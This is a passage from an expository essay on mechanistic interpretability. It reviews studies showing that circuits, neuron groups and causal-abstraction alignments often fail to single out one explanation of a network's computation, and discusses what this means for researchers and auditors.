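Méloux and colleagues applied both strategies to networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. For the first strategy, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron with a logic gate by treating one range of its activations as 0 and another as 1. A labeling was consistent if applying each neuron's gate to the labels of its inputs always gave the neuron's own label. The circuits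 had about 536 consistent labelings each on average, and 45,543 in total. For the second strategy, they tried only two algorithms, and 159 ways of placing the algorithms' variables in the network passed every test.

These totals include many near-duplicates. For one circuit in another network of the same size, the paper lists all 24 labelings. Two of them differ only at the output neuron, which has two inputs, X and Y. In one, the output is "not X", and in the other it is "Y and not X". These gates disagree only when X and Y are both 0. That never happens in a normal run, because X is 0 only when A and B differ, and Y is 0 only when A and B are both 1. A researcher could choose between the labelings by forcing X and Y to 0 and looking at the output.

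The same network also fits four of the 56 XOR formulas that the researchers tested. One is the first algorithm above, and another is "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". The second uses the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped, so few people would call it a different explanation. But the variable "A or B" can be assigned to either of two first-layer neurons, so its location is ambiguous even after we remove such duplicates.

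The ambiguity grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of successful placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labeled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but more than doubled the number of labelings.

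Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a large network, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. The ambiguity therefore extends beyond networks that compute logic gates.

### Testing an algorithm by intervention

The second strategy relies on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match its variables to parts of the network's state so that changing a variable has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part. The usual test is an interchange intervention. Researchers copy part of the network's state from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, then make the same swap for the matching variable in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm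 then give the same answer.

Even a perfect IIA can leave two algorithms standing. Suppose a network for XOR has three hidden neurons:

- u = A or B
- v = A and B
- w = A

Its output is u − v, and we read any output of at least ½ as 1. The neuron w does not affect the output.

The first algorithm fits if we match "A or B" to u and "A and B" to v. For example, if the base input is (1, 1) and we copy v from the source input (0, 0), the output becomes 1 − 0 = 1. In the algorithm, "A or B" is still 1 and "A and B" is now 0, so its answer is also 1. The outputs also match for the other swaps.

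The second algorithm also fits. Let r = w − v and s = u − w. On all four inputs, r equals "A and not B" and s equals "B and not A". The output u − v equals r + s, so it is at least 1 whenever r or s is 1, as the algorithm requires. If we patch r or s while holding the other and w fixed, the network and the second algorithm always agree. Both algorithms therefore have an IIA of 1 on the same three neurons.

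If we remove w, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give u = 1 and v = 0, but "A and not B" is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. We therefore can't compute "A and not B" from u and v, which rules out the second algorithm at this layer. The smaller network loses information about its input, which leaves fewer possible explanations of how it works. Including w makes the layer injective, which allows the second algorithm as an explanation even though the network never uses w.

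### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove a general version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They describe each layer with an alignment map φ, a bijection that converts the layer's state into a new list of numbers. Researchers patch some of these numbers, then use the inverse of φ to return to an ordinary state. In the example, φ turns (u, v, w) into (r, s, w). That map is linear, as in most research, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any bijection.

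If φ can be any bijection, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer gives different states to different inputs.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

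The proof relies heavily on injectivity. If a state comes from only one input, it determines the value of every variable the algorithm would compute from that input, so φ can assign the state new coordinates from which those values can be read. Patching then produces combinations of coordinates that no input produces. The inverse of φ sends each of these combinations to an unused state that leads the network to give the answer the algorithm prescribes. There are always enough unused states, because if one state clearly favors an answer, so do the uncountably many states close to it, and the inputs and patches use only countably many.

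The map in this proof is a lookup table. The network contributes little beyond keeping its inputs distinct and being able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting, and they don't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

They also prove that randomly initialized transformers almost surely meet the injectivity condition, and Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem extends this to trained transformers. So injectivity, which makes it possible to recover a prompt from hidden states, also makes it harder to tell which algorithm produced those states.

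In practice, Sutter and colleagues could often learn such maps. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the earlier two-name task, in which the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Their candidate algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, the IIA was perfect even for randomly initialized models of every size. Those models can't do the task, so the map itself must have learned to do it. Linear maps gave near-perfect IIA only on fully trained models.

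Testing on names absent from the map's training data exposed the problem. The alignment with the untrained 410-million-parameter model failed, while the trained model still had a perfect IIA with a non-linear map and a fairly high one with a linear map. But such tests won't catch every false alignment. In another task, a small untrained network reached an IIA above 80% on inputs the map had not seen.

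The choice of map also changes where in the network a variable seems to be. In that second task, the network decides whether two pairs of vectors match, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The variables for "this pair is equal" seemed much harder to find in the third layer than in the first when the maps were linear, but they fit almost perfectly in every layer when the maps were non-linear.

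In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm each network used, because they had trained one to use "(a and b) or (b and c)" and another to use the equivalent formula "b and (a or c)". With linear maps, each network had a perfect IIA for its own algorithm and only about 75% or 65% for the other. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. Linear maps can therefore distinguish two algorithms that always give the same output, but this test favoured them because training had placed each variable in its own group of neurons, where a linear map could find it.

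The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while an unrestricted map can find variables that the network doesn't use.

There is some reason to prefer linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly and uses causally. Some features need several dimensions but can still be linear. However, small recurrent networks do use clearly non-linear representations, and the lack of examples in large language models is weak evidence because most searches use linear methods. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

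### Different circuits that do the same job

Research in 2026 moved these questions from toy networks to pretrained language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses different circuits for common and rare words. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew one set of tokens from each of four frequency bands, plus a control set that followed the tokens' natural frequencies. For each set, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 75 circuits in all.

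The extraction method, ACDC, goes through the connections between a model's components and removes those that have little effect on the output. The resulting circuits differed between token-frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. Someone who compared only the circuits' structure might conclude that the model handles rare tokens differently.

But connections found in only one band's circuit also helped with the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between bands also indicated that they were interchangeable. Even repeated extractions from the same band gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If either of two connections is enough, ACDC can remove either one but not both, and small differences in the inputs can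 determine which one it keeps.

A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task in which one cue calls for copying from the prompt and another for recalling a memorized answer. The same procedure found both structural and functional differences in six models that used different components for the two rules. In the main experiment, the procedure could reliably detect an advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. These results don't rule out differences at particular token positions, or between features inside a component.

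The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide all of this. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that doing this, rather than keeping only the connections ACDC had selected, raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

### Different circuits that do different jobs

Two months later, Mahale (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity*, which asks whether two competent analysts who study the same model with the same tool would report the same thing. The answer matters for the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work.

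The study used GPT-2 Small and the two-name task, and varied seven choices, including how to remove a connection, how to measure success and how strictly to select which connections to keep. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about whether the behavior depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and how widely it is distributed.

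Two randomly chosen combinations of choices led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of the combinations, attributed the behavior to early layers, and the next, produced by 28.5%, attributed it to late layers. The measure of success was the most influential choice, but fixing it reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only the layers of circuits of the same size, the circuits still disagreed 27.1% of the time. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the discovered circuits do contain information about the model.

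The circuits themselves overlapped little. For the median pair, only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. This is partly because the circuits ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 connections. Even if a circuit of 5,000 connections contained all of a circuit of 10, their overlap would be only 0.2%.

Size doesn't explain why the circuits behaved differently. Two circuits disagreed about 40% of the time, and their agreement was hardly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Mahale presents this as a direct rebuttal of the idea that discovery methods merely pick different but equivalent circuits.

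The answer is only partly convincing. If two circuits each gave the full model's answer on 95% of prompts, they could disagree with each other on at most 10%. A 40% disagreement rate therefore means that many of these circuits do not reproduce the model's behavior. This may be because of how the study selected them. It chose just over half by comprehensiveness, which normally measures how much removing a circuit damages the behavior. Removing a few important connections can ruin a behavior that those connections could never produce alone. The study chose only 877 of the 7,561 circuits by sufficiency, which measures how well a circuit works by itself.

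The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one extraction method and compared circuits that perform the task. Mahale varied the method and compared all the resulting circuits, whether or not they performed the task. The first result suggests that working circuits can be interchangeable, and the second suggests that a published, defensible procedure often doesn't produce a working circuit.

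The methods may not explain the whole difference, because the studies also used different models, tasks and discovery algorithms. A more direct test would be to check whether Mahale's circuits still point to different layers when only those that reproduce the model's answers are included. Circuits can give the same answers and still point to different layers, which would be a problem for anyone who has to document how the system works.

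### Testing every part of a neuron group

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After researchers removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. The chosen neurons matter, but the demonstration doesn't show whether all 18 are necessary or whether removing other neurons would have had the same effect.

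To find out, Yavuz studied similar two-step questions in three smaller models. One question asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt that asked only the first step, such as "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" Yavuz counted a flip if this made the model rank the intermediate answer, France, above the final answer, Paris. Twelve neurons have 4,096 possible subsets, few enough to test them all.

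| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Neurons in the smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. But the full group was rarely necessary, and for 17 of the 28 questions whose answers flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

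Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, compared with 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory, having chosen the cutoff after seeing some of the data.

Simple addition could explain the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1. If the lead is 3, any four neurons flip the answer, so there are 495 smallest subsets that flip it, and up to three of them can be chosen without overlap. If the lead is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight share at least four. The measured combined effects were roughly additive, although somewhat smaller than the sum of the individual effects. Non-overlapping subsets may therefore be parts of one shared total instead of separate mechanisms.

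Another experiment shows why the type of intervention matters. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities. The effect carried over to new questions, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The model depends on the selected neurons being active, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry anything specific to the question. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. By the usual standards, the zeroing results alone would have suggested that these neurons hold information about capitals.

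The Lion King-style groups passed a stricter test, since activations from other questions changed their effect. But those activations also reduced the lead substantially, so part of the original effect came from disrupting the answer rather than supplying the intermediate answer. The groups worked on rephrased versions of the same question but much less well on other questions.

### Choosing among explanations

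Redundancy is often a real property of the network. In GPT-2 Small, some attention heads take over when researchers disable the ones that normally do the job. If either of two components is enough, a complete explanation has to include both and state that either is sufficient. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, but this can leave out both members of a redundant pair if each appears in only half the runs. Redundancy also explains only why a variable can have several locations, not which of two algorithms the network follows.

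Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation. In the three-neuron XOR network, this favors the first algorithm, which matches each variable to a single neuron and ignores w. It helps less when the candidates are about equally simple. Méloux and colleagues question whether an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it has one extra node, and sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. The preference also assumes that the network's own procedure is simple, which training does not guarantee. Restricting φ to linear maps has the same weakness.

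Researchers can also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it should account for the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out. Additional interventions can also help. In the XOR network, copying w from the input (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0) leaves the output at 0. But r becomes 1, so under the second algorithm the output should seemingly be 1. A defender of that algorithm could reply that the test is unfair because it changes s to −1, a value the algorithm doesn't allow. Whether the test counts depends on which interventions we accept, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* connects the dispute over linear maps to that same choice.

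An explanation can be useful without being unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Likewise, someone who only wants to change a model's answer can use any group of neurons that works reliably on the relevant inputs. Méloux and colleagues consider this position legitimate, as long as researchers say what their explanation is for.

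An auditor needs more than that, because two auditors should reach compatible conclusions. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit for official documentation only if nearly all defensible analyses lead to it, or at least 80% under the loosest standard. Only 41% of analyses led to the most common statement about GPT-2 Small. Agreement was higher for less specific statements, but even when only two statements were possible, 73% of analyses led to the more common one.
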